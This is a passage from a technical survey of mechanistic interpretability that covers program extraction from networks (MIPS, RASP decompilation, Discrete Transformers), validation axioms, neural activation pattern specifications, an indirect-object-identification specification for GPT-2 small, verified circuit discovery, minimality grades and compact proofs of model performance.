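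Other researchers blame the units of analysis. A list of 3,200 neurons may be long because neurons are the wrong units, and a better decomposition could give a shorter description of the same computation. The lookup features in Claude offer some support for this view, since one feature explains a step in sums, tables and citations. But in most tasks, features have so far recurred across queries much less than whole components have, and Claude's features come from a replacement network that reproduces the model imperfectly.

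In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead. They trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections, and then pruned the models to isolate the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. These circuits were smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow many of the connections. The best argument for this approach is that circuits in current models may be tangled because of how the models are trained, and people can change the training.

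Gao and colleagues report that making a model sparser reduces its ability, and that it remains difficult to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, so this limit may move. Sparse training might discourage duplicate procedures, but it wouldn't necessarily leave only one per task, because a model that adds by combining an estimate with a last digit needs a procedure for each. A specification extracted from a sparse model applies to an ordinary dense model only if someone shows that the two compute the same thing, and the team's attempts to connect sparse models to existing dense ones were still preliminary.

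## Writing an extracted algorithm as a program or specification

A rule like "discard the name that occurs twice" is easy to understand, but it doesn't determine what happens when both names occur twice. A program has to cover such cases, because a computer has to run it. Researchers can compare the program's output with the network's on as many inputs as they like, and try to prove things about the program that would be very hard to prove about millions of weights.

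### From a recurrent network to Python

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, goes from a task to Python code without human help. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory, the hidden state, from each item to the next. For each item xᵢ, the network computes a new hidden state hᵢ and an output yᵢ:

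hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

The method has four steps.

1. Search for the smallest network that answers every test example correctly.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights produce the same outputs, so MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state until as many weights as possible are zero or whole numbers.
3. Cluster the hidden states that occur, and label each cluster with integers or bits. The network then becomes a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.
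4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and insert them into a Python loop.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers and b is the carry, the extracted program computes

output digit = b XOR c XOR d,
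new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

This is ordinary column addition in base 2. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including untested ones. The proof applies to the program, and it extends to the network only if the clustering and rounding changed none of the network's answers.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The networks were tiny, with 16 tasks needing a hidden state of only one number and none needing more than 81. Some tasks failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous values and so had no finite set of states to extract, as happened when it had to find the most frequent number in a list. The computation needed for labelling also grows quickly, because MIPS tries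 every way of assigning bit strings to clusters. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that the network had learned perfectly, so a program that solves one of these tasks also matches the network on the tested inputs. If a network makes mistakes, a program that solves the task correctly won't match it. These results don't show whether MIPS could produce a program that reproduces those mistakes.

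### Decompiling a transformer

A transformer has no single hidden state to turn into a table, because each position can read from all earlier ones. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, therefore translate it into a version of RASP, the language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. A program in their version starts with two variables, the token and the position, and has four main operations:

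- "select" scores how well each earlier position matches the current one;
- "aggregate" turns those scores into weights and averages a variable over the positions, as an attention head does;
- an element-wise operation transforms the variables at each position separately, as an MLP block does;
- "project" turns a variable into logits.

The translation from model to program is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation without changing the model's output. But the program needs a separate variable for every path through the attention heads, so it grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a model with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a model with four such layers.

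The second stage shortens the program by removing lines and inputs that have little effect on the predictions. It does this in steps, to avoid writing out the full program. For the most-frequent-character task, the programs for both models shrank to three lines. The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with named operations from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position", and keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the model.

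One extracted program copies a string that has no repeated tokens. Apart from special rules for the start and end of the copy, it works as follows.

1. At every position, fetch the token just before it and store it as "previous".
2. Find the position whose "previous" equals the current token, and fetch the token there.
3. Output that token.

Suppose the model has read "d b a c", a separator, and then "d b". The current token is "b", and the position whose "previous" is "b" holds "a", so the program outputs "a". If the original string were "d b a b c", two positions would follow a "b", and the program would mix "a" and "c". The condition that no token may occur twice in the original string therefore follows from the program. The mechanism is the pair of previous-token and induction heads that also appears in the IOI circuit.

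This program works for strings of different lengths because position is a variable in it. A circuit drawn over particular positions would need separate edges for every position where the matching token might appear. Huang and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of programs over circuits.

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Decompilation counted as successful if it produced a program that matched the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some model handled the longer inputs, and failed on the three for which none did. Among 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets), models handled longer inputs on 14, and decompilation succeeded on nine of those.

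Huang and colleagues see the failures as informative, since a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably has no short program to find. That is a reasonable conclusion about transformers but inconvenient for anyone who needs a specification, because a description would be most useful for the models that make mistakes. When the team required a match only on the training lengths, some of these models became decompilable, but the resulting programs didn't explain the failures on longer inputs because they no longer matched the model there. The 90% threshold is also too low to support a claim about every input.

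The team did not apply the method to large language models. They think a short program probably could not describe a whole language model, but suggest that the model might contain short sub-programs for particular tasks. The presence of induction heads hints at this.

### A transformer built for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture to make extraction easier. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result to the list, so results don't mix. An attention head copies one number from one position. A small MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one. Early in training, these components can use weighted mixtures of their possible inputs, but training gradually forces each to use specific ones.

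To extract the code, the method tests whether each head reads from a fixed number of positions back or selects the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small MLP, a program searches for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. The method then works backwards from the answer, substituting these descriptions until only the original input remains.

One task is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and x′, is 1. Multiplying out the published code, whose coefficients are rounded to two decimals, gives roughly

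0.99x + 0.99x′ − 2.00xx′ + 0.01,

which Zhang and colleagues simplify to x + x′ − 2xx′. The simplified formula is exactly right for bits, and the raw code agrees with it after rounding to the nearest whole number. Even here, though, the readable version is slightly cleaner than what the network computes.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. The method also found formulas that closely approximate five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. The benchmark left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express. Accuracy on binary addition reached only 99%, possibly because a carry may have to travel along the whole number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing information along a sequence may require more layers as the sequence gets longer.

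The architecture also lets researchers influence which algorithm the model learns. When they removed the MLPs from a model that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to do so with attention instead of arithmetic. But an existing language model would have to be retrained with this architecture, and the experiments don't show how much of its ability it would keep.

### Checking each step of a description

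A program can give the same answers as a network while taking different steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore propose tests that also apply to the steps in between. They tried them on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a formula such as

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂),

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

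The model's first layer groups the symbols into clauses. The second layer tests assignments by brute force. It has 34 important neurons, each of which responds when the formula is true under certain of the 32 possible assignments. If any one of them is strongly active, the model answers that the formula has a solution. Much faster methods exist for large 2-SAT problems, but brute force is practical with five variables.

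Palumbo and colleagues compare this description with the network using two translations. An abstraction function α turns the network's internal vectors into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and a concretisation function γ turns symbols back into vectors. Four axioms then require the description and the network to match on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

| | Same symbols as the network | Same final answer after substitution |
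|---|---|---|
| One step, starting from the network's own state | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps so far, starting from the input | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The axioms in the lower row are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps matches on 99% of inputs, that alone guarantees a match for the whole sequence on only 80%.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the evaluation step. In the simple description, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on a list makes the formula true. The detailed description uses decision trees, which also allow some assignments to reduce a neuron's activity. The table shows the upper limit of the error rate at 95% confidence, which was the same for single steps and for all steps so far.

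| Step described | Symbols differ | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping into clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluating assignments, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Evaluating assignments, detailed description | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description is wrong about the neurons on nearly a third of formulas, yet substituting it changes fewer answers than substituting the detailed one, so it would score better on a test of answers alone. Such a test would be acceptable for a behavioural specification, but an algorithmic specification is meant to describe the steps, and the simple description is clearly worse at describing them.

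The results also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when translating the symbols back. Without this boost, substituting the detailed description changed 24.9% of answers. The on-or-off symbols leave out how strongly a neuron responds, which affects the network's output. In a second study, which tested a known account of modular addition, one step matched perfectly when internal states with the same later effects counted as equal, but not at all when the comparison used numbers rounded to one decimal. A specification that describes internal steps must therefore include the translations.

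All four axioms are claims about rates. The table lists 0.004% rather than zero for a test that found no mismatches, because even a large sample can't rule out rare exceptions.

### Specifications over neuron activity

One can write a specification without knowing the algorithm by using a neural activation pattern (NAP), which lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. The specification requires the network to give a certain output for every input that produces this pattern. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for image classifiers in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* because the usual specifications covered too little. Those specifications cover only images in which every pixel is within a small amount of its value in a known image. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, two images of the same digit always differ by more than the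 largest amount used in a 2021 verification competition. Specifications around the training images therefore covered none of the test images.

To mine a pattern for the digit 1, the researchers only need to run the network on all training images of a 1 and count how often each neuron is active. With a threshold δ of, say, 0.99, a neuron goes on the active list if it is active for at least 99% of the images, and on the inactive list if it is active for at most 1%. The pattern doesn't constrain the other neurons. A verifier called Marabou then searches all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like a digit, for one that fits the pattern but gets a different label. The specification holds if Marabou can prove that there is none.

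| δ | Test images of a 1 that fit the pattern, out of 1,135 | Test images of other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern's lists, so fewer images fit the pattern. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that fits the pattern for 1 as a 1. The proof therefore covers 84% of the test images of a 1, which the researchers had not used to build the pattern. The patterns for the other digits fitted 71% to 82% of their own test images. Geng and colleagues also proved that, at this setting, no input can fit the patterns of two digits at once.

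Mined patterns include many neurons that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a basic method for removing them, which frees one neuron at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the proof still works. Every neuron that stays free widens the set of inputs covered. Because this can take one call to the verifier per neuron, one variant frees random groups of neurons together. Another uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong output. If such an example differs from a verified pattern in only one neuron, that neuron has to stay in the pattern.

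The team showed the benefit on a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. Specifications around three reference points covered 4% of the situations in which the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern mined from the whole region covered 26%, and shortening it raised the coverage to 32%. On VGG-19, a much larger image network, the team could estimate which neurons mattered, but verification was impractical.

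Patterns are suited to reuse because a program can check whether a new input fits as soon as the network has processed it. The network has also produced its answer by then, so the pattern doesn't save any computation and is more useful as a certificate that the answer belongs to a set on which the network's behaviour is proven. People can't tell from the pattern which images it covers. Useful patterns may be even harder to find in language models. In Li and Subramani's experiments, few of the neurons that mattered for one query recurred in others, so a pattern common to a whole task might be too short to prove anything.

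### A specification for indirect object identification

For IOI, the evidence is good enough to write a full specification and check which clauses hold. The specification below is for GPT-2 small and the template sentences that Wang and colleagues used.

| Clause | Wording | Support from current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input condition | The query fills one of the 15 templates with two different names, a place and an object from fixed lists. One name occurs twice and the other once. | A short program can check it. |
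| Output condition | The name that occurs once has a higher logit than the name that occurs twice. | False for about 0.7% of queries. The evidence supports it for at least 99% of randomly drawn queries. |
| Structural clause | The output condition still holds when only the 26 circuit heads work normally, at their listed positions. Averages over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names replace all other head outputs. All MLP blocks keep running. | Supported only on average: 87% of the preference for the right name remains. |
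| Algorithmic clause | Earlier heads find the repeated name and pass on the position where it first occurred. The name movers then attend less to that position and copy the other name. | Supported as the main route on average, but not for every query. |

The input condition excludes the sentences with an extra mention of Mary. Excluding the remaining failures would require a property that identifies them in advance. Listing them would make the output condition true without explaining anything. Because the lists of names, places and objects are finite, someone could also check the output condition by running the model on every possible query, without knowing the circuit.

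The 87% is an average, so it can't show whether the structural clause holds. Checking the clause would require recording, for each query, whether the right name still comes first.

If the algorithmic clause held exactly for every query, and nothing else in the model outweighed the name movers, the output condition would follow from it. The clause currently omits the negative name movers and the backup heads, and it does not explain the errors. The evidence that position matters more than the name is strong, but it too consists of averages. The clause may also need two versions, because Franco and colleagues found that the signals directing one name mover point in opposite directions for the two name orders. With Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, one could assign each step an error rate after defining how to translate between symbols and vectors.

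### Description and requirement

The output condition in this specification is a requirement that comes from English usage, and it would be the same even if GPT-2 small failed it. The structural and algorithmic clauses describe what GPT-2 small does, and would probably change if someone trained the model differently.

A perfect description of a model includes its errors. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so a faithful program for its addition would give the same wrong answers, and anyone who used that program as the requirement would have to count a corrected model as faulty. Geng and colleagues call the verified pattern for the digit 1 a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of that digit, but they also show a test image that fits the pattern and is officially labelled 7. The label may well be wrong, since they use the image to illustrate that data can be imperfect.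 We can't tell from the proof, because it only establishes how the network classifies inputs that fit the pattern.

Software engineers know this problem from specification mining, which infers rules from traces, the records of a program's runs. Suppose a program opened a file in 100 recorded runs and closed it in 98 of them. A mining tool might propose the rule that the program must close every file it opens, and flag the two exceptions as possible bugs. This works if most of the recorded behaviour is correct. If the program never closed its files, the tool would not find this rule and might propose one that treats the bug as normal. Engineers therefore treat mined rules as candidates for a person to review.

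The same reasoning applies to language models. GPT-2 small rarely makes errors on IOI, so its most common behaviour indicates the right rule. But the model also has a gender bias, which Wu and Barez traced in individual sentences. A rule mined from the model on sentences where the bias is consistent would contain the bias.

An extracted description can still help prove that a network meets a requirement, if one proof shows that the network matches the description and another shows that the description meets the requirement. Michaud and colleagues supplied the second proof for binary addition, where the requirement was that the output be the correct sum. But people often use machine learning because they can't write the requirement down, a problem that Geng and colleagues compare to the chicken and the egg. In those cases, people can at least review a readable description and object to it,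 because a two-line rule for carrying digits is much easier to check than a list of hundreds of neurons.

### An attempt at the whole chain

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer than MIPS or RASP decompilation to connecting a language model, an extracted program and a formal check. It uses a GPT-2-scale transformer with a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks. After training, the researchers removed the model's normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with synthesised programs. They restricted the later calibration of the model with these programs so that it couldn't create a new path that bypassed them. They then verified the circuit over a stated set of 1,280 queries.

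The checks test, for example, whether each edge is necessary under a stated form of ablation. Verifying arbitrary language models from end to end is explicitly outside the paper's scope. The verified model was also altered, so the result applies to the original only to the extent that the alterations can be shown to have preserved its behaviour. The result covers only 1,280 queries, and any other query needs a further argument, even if it differs from one of them by a single word.

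## Proving that a circuit or description matches the model

A computer can check a description against a model on 1,280 queries by running both and comparing the answers. This doesn't work when the set of inputs is too large to list or is a continuous region with infinitely many members, such as all images that differ only slightly from a known one. A proof for such a set has to cover many inputs at once.

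### What a verifier does

A verifier receives a network, a condition on the inputs, and a description of the outputs that would break the specification. In the version of the problem used in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), the verifier answers "no" if some input that meets the condition produces a forbidden output, and "yes" if no such input exists.

Suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1 and computes

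y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The output is x without its sign, so it never exceeds 1. A simple verifier works out a range for each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so it concludes that y is at most 2. It can't prove the true claim that y stays below 1.5, because the ranges don't record that the two neurons are never active together. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this, since one of the neurons is 0 in each half. But n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ such cases, so verifiers for larger networks usually tolerate loose ranges and return "unknown" when they can't decide. A proof from such a verifier is still valid, but a failure to find one doesn't mean that the claim is false.

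*Towards Verifiable Transformers* describes a failure of this kind in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that closes quotation marks and brackets. For half of the 128 inputs in each task, the verifier couldn't determine whether small changes to an internal vector would alter the answer, although no search found one that did. In a version of the model without normalisation, the verifier proved that such changes would not alter the answer for any input.

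Testing on samples takes much less work but supports a weaker claim. If a model passes all 100,000 randomly drawn queries, its failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 30,000 failures among a billion queries.

The same paper shows how this happens with circuits. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, one circuit chose the right closing bracket on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit selected on 512 prompts got 255 of 256 new ones right. In a separate experiment, a short program for closing quotation marks matched every example in its dataset, but a solver then found a three-symbol input for which the program gave the wrong mark.

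### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier while searching for the circuit, so every circuit they find comes with a proof. They define two guarantees, in which f(z) is the model's output on input z, and f_C(z | α) is the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values α.

A circuit is input-robust if, with α fixed (at zero, for example),

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region Z.

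Here δ is the largest output difference the researcher will accept. The region might contain every image that differs from one of several reference images by at most a small amount at each pixel.

A circuit is patching-robust if, for each reference input x,

‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the outside components take on some input in Z.

The second guarantee addresses Miller and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores depend on the choice of replacement values. A patching-robust circuit has to work with every replacement value the model could produce within the region.

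Verifiers normally examine one network, but these claims involve two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the copy receives the reference input, while the full model receives any input in the region and passes the copy its values for the components outside the circuit. A single query can combine input and patching robustness.

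The search starts with the whole model and considers each component in turn, removing it only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still within δ. The team compared this with an otherwise identical search that tested sampled inputs instead of using the verifier. They used image networks from the verification literature and found one circuit for each of 100 small batches of images. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the circuits consisted of neurons, and for the other datasets they consisted of convolutional filters, which detect a local pattern anywhere in the image.

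| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Circuits that hold over the region, sampled | Average size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits hold over the region because the search never removes a component without a proof. They have only about one to three more components than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits were therefore missing very few components, but sampling did not show which ones.

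The results for patching were similar. Circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements stayed faithful over the full range of replacements in only 33% to 63% of cases. The proven circuits were about the same size, or slightly smaller for MNIST, and each took between 3 and 90 minutes.

Each circuit covers only one batch of images and the inputs close to them. Every new batch needs its own circuit and proof, so the method doesn't yet provide a reusable description. Unlike *Certified Circuits*, however, it guarantees how a circuit behaves on those nearby inputs without testing them.

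### Four meanings of "minimal"

A specification should not list parts that do nothing, but there are several ways to define a circuit without superfluous parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x₂ because equal values cancel in pairs. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ for all four possible inputs.

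| Grade | Requirement | Example | What is still superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a node whose removal breaks the circuit | All six nodes (removing v₁ breaks it) | v₆, which is always 0 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ together, since they cancel |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | Nothing, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
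| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | Nothing |

The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, also meets the second requirement, so the table uses the whole network instead.

More than one circuit can meet even the third grade, subset-minimality. The circuit v₁ is subset-minimal, and so are four pairs that don't include it, each combining one of v₂ and v₃ with one of v₄ and v₅.

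Higher grades of minimality require more proofs. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, which would be about 15 for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Going through the components once takes one check each, or 32,491 in total. Repeating this until no single component can be removed may take as many checks as the square of the number of components, which would be up to about a billion. In this method, each check is a separate verification problem.

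A single pass can also stop too early. In the toy network, it would remove v₆ and stop at v₁ to v₅, because removing any one of these breaks the circuit, even though v₂ and v₃ could be removed together. This can't happen if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass then ends in a subset-minimal circuit. But common faithfulness scores aren't monotonic. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding the backup and negative heads to the crude IOI circuit lowered its score.

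Requiring both kinds of robustness makes the test monotonic under two conditions. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and taking some of the outside components' values from one input and the rest from another must always give a combination that the network can produce. The second condition is demanding. In the toy network, for example, v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, so the network can't produce a combination in which they differ.

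With a monotonic test, researchers can also use blocking sets to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components of which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit contains A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. The smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of this selection is still a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In the experiments, the team looked for blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits from the ordinary search matched the lower limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuits exist.

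A blocking set such as {B, C} also expresses redundancy precisely, so a specification could use one to describe the interchangeable edges in the Pythia models' copying circuits.

### How hard the search is in principle

Testing every possible circuit is infeasible, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search are intractable even for simple networks made only of MLP layers. In the worst case, the computation needed by any method for these versions probably grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Some versions remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, a concept the paper introduced, is one of the less demanding goals that remain feasible.

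These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Finding the smallest selection from a list of blocking sets is also intractable in theory, but Hadad and colleagues note that modern solvers often manage it. The theory still rules out a general method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit quickly in every network, so there will rarely be a proof that a specification's circuit is the smallest possible.

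### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The verifier in these experiments needed no explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an explanation to shorten the proof. It proves statements of the form "the model's accuracy on a random input is at least b".

Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, b can't exceed the true accuracy. The record of running the program makes up most of the proof, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations. An empty proof takes none but establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should allow a proof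 that takes far fewer operations than running every input and still establishes a bound well above 0%.

The test case was Max-of-K, in which a model reads K numbers and outputs the largest. With K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible sequences. The 151 transformers trained on this task each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

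The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the sequence contains 31, 30 and two much smaller numbers, 31 gets about 77% of the attention. If it contains 31 and three copies of 30, this share falls to about 53%, so the margin for the right answer is much smaller.

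In the sequence 7, 31, 20, 12, the largest number is 31, and the last number, 12, matters separately because the model answers from the last position. Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right about this sequence if it is right about every simplified version that keeps the 31 and the final 12 and fills the other places with only one further number from the sequence, such as 7, 31, 7, 12 or 20, 31, 20, 12. This holds because attention takes a weighted average, and an average of several numbers' effects can't be worse than the worst of them. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, about 64³ or 262,144 of them, assuming the least favourable order for each. They call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

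Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers far below the maximum get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so these proofs can check one worst case instead of every possibility.

| Proof | Proven accuracy, average over 151 models | Operations | Free parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
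| Best sub-cubic proof listed | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and loses less than five points of accuracy. The advantage would increase with longer sequences. There are about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten numbers, but the cubic proof would still involve checking combinations of three.

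The averaging trick doubles the bound with no noticeable increase in computation. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y + z, y is between 0 and 10, and z is between 0 and 1. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 and −10, which only proves that the sum is at least −10, although y cancels and the true minimum is 0. The trick first moves the average of g over z, −y + 0.5, from g into f. The two parts are then 0.5 and z − 0.5, with minimums of 0.5 and −0.5, so the bound is exactly 0. To use the trick well, a researcher has to know which quantities vary together, and can learn this from the explanation.

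Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with average or sampled values, whereas a proof must use the values that hurt the model's performance most. A better explanation limits how much damage those values can do, so the tightness of the bound is also a test of the explanation. Some of the proofs treated attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and these usually gave tighter bounds for models that fit this description more closely.

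These proofs concern a rate, but the cubic proof also identifies the sequences it covers, which are those whose simplified versions all pass. Someone could use that test as an input condition, and the model would provably be right on every sequence that meets it.

### Using proofs to compare explanations

Researchers can compare competing explanations of a model by turning each into a proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) does this for networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In the group S4, for example, the elements are the 24 ways to reorder four objects, and the network must predict the result of applying one reordering after another. Earlier studies had given inconsistent explanations of such networks. The paper proposes a new explanation and reports that it leads to shorter proofs with tighter bounds than the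 earlier ones for S4 and for S5, the corresponding group for five objects.

Compact proofs are more decisive than most ways of choosing between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising because they take several of the pair's criteria into account at once. The tightness of the bound reflects an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. But the result also depends on who writes the proof, since a clever trick can double a bound without changing the explanation.

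### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify one main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models: every explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. These effects mostly cancel when the model runs, but a proof can't rely on this without a justification.

The attention scores in the Max-of-K models come from a product of four matrices, and they depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Computing the whole product takes time, so the proof can be shortened by simplifying each matrix first. Each simplification causes only a small error, but assuming that these errors combine in the worst possible way gave a limit on the total error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

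As a hypothetical example, if each of four factors can be up to 10% too high, their product can be up to 46% too high. With four such factors in each of 12 successive layers, the error could be almost 100 times the correct value.

There may be no short explanation for why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that assume the noise behaves typically. Such estimates might scale to larger models but, like tests, they would not guarantee the result. The Max-of-K transformers also have no MLP blocks or layer normalisation, both of which can introduce further errors.

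### How far a replacement network is from the model

A proof about features must also account for how the replacement network containing them differs from the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measured this difference for sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

They first examined whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded. Minor rewordings replace one word with a synonym, while in major ones a language model rewrites the whole sentence except for a target word. For each sentence, they recorded the model's internal vectors at the target word across all the rewordings, and used the lowest and highest value of each coordinate as the bounds of a box. They then searched the box for the vector whose 20 strongest features overlapped least with those of the original. The table gives the Jaccard index between the two sets of features,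 averaged over the layers.

| Model | Autoencoder, minor | Autoencoder, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An index of 0.78 means that 17 or 18 of the 20 features stay the same, and an index of 0.13 means that only four or five do. These figures somewhat understate how stable the features are under ordinary rewording, because a vector inside the box doesn't have to come from any actual sentence. The target words also have many meanings, which makes the test harder.

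To bound the gap itself, they used a verifier to find a δ such that

|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every vector h in the box.

For autoencoders, the verifier compares h with its reconstruction and gives an upper bound δ on the true gap between them. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound.

The main technical difficulty is the size of the autoencoders. The one for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers, and the one for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072. Ladner and Althoff calculate the bound without tracking all the features' ranges together. They also subtract the approximations of the two networks before computing the final range, so that whatever the networks have in common cancels. Verification took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

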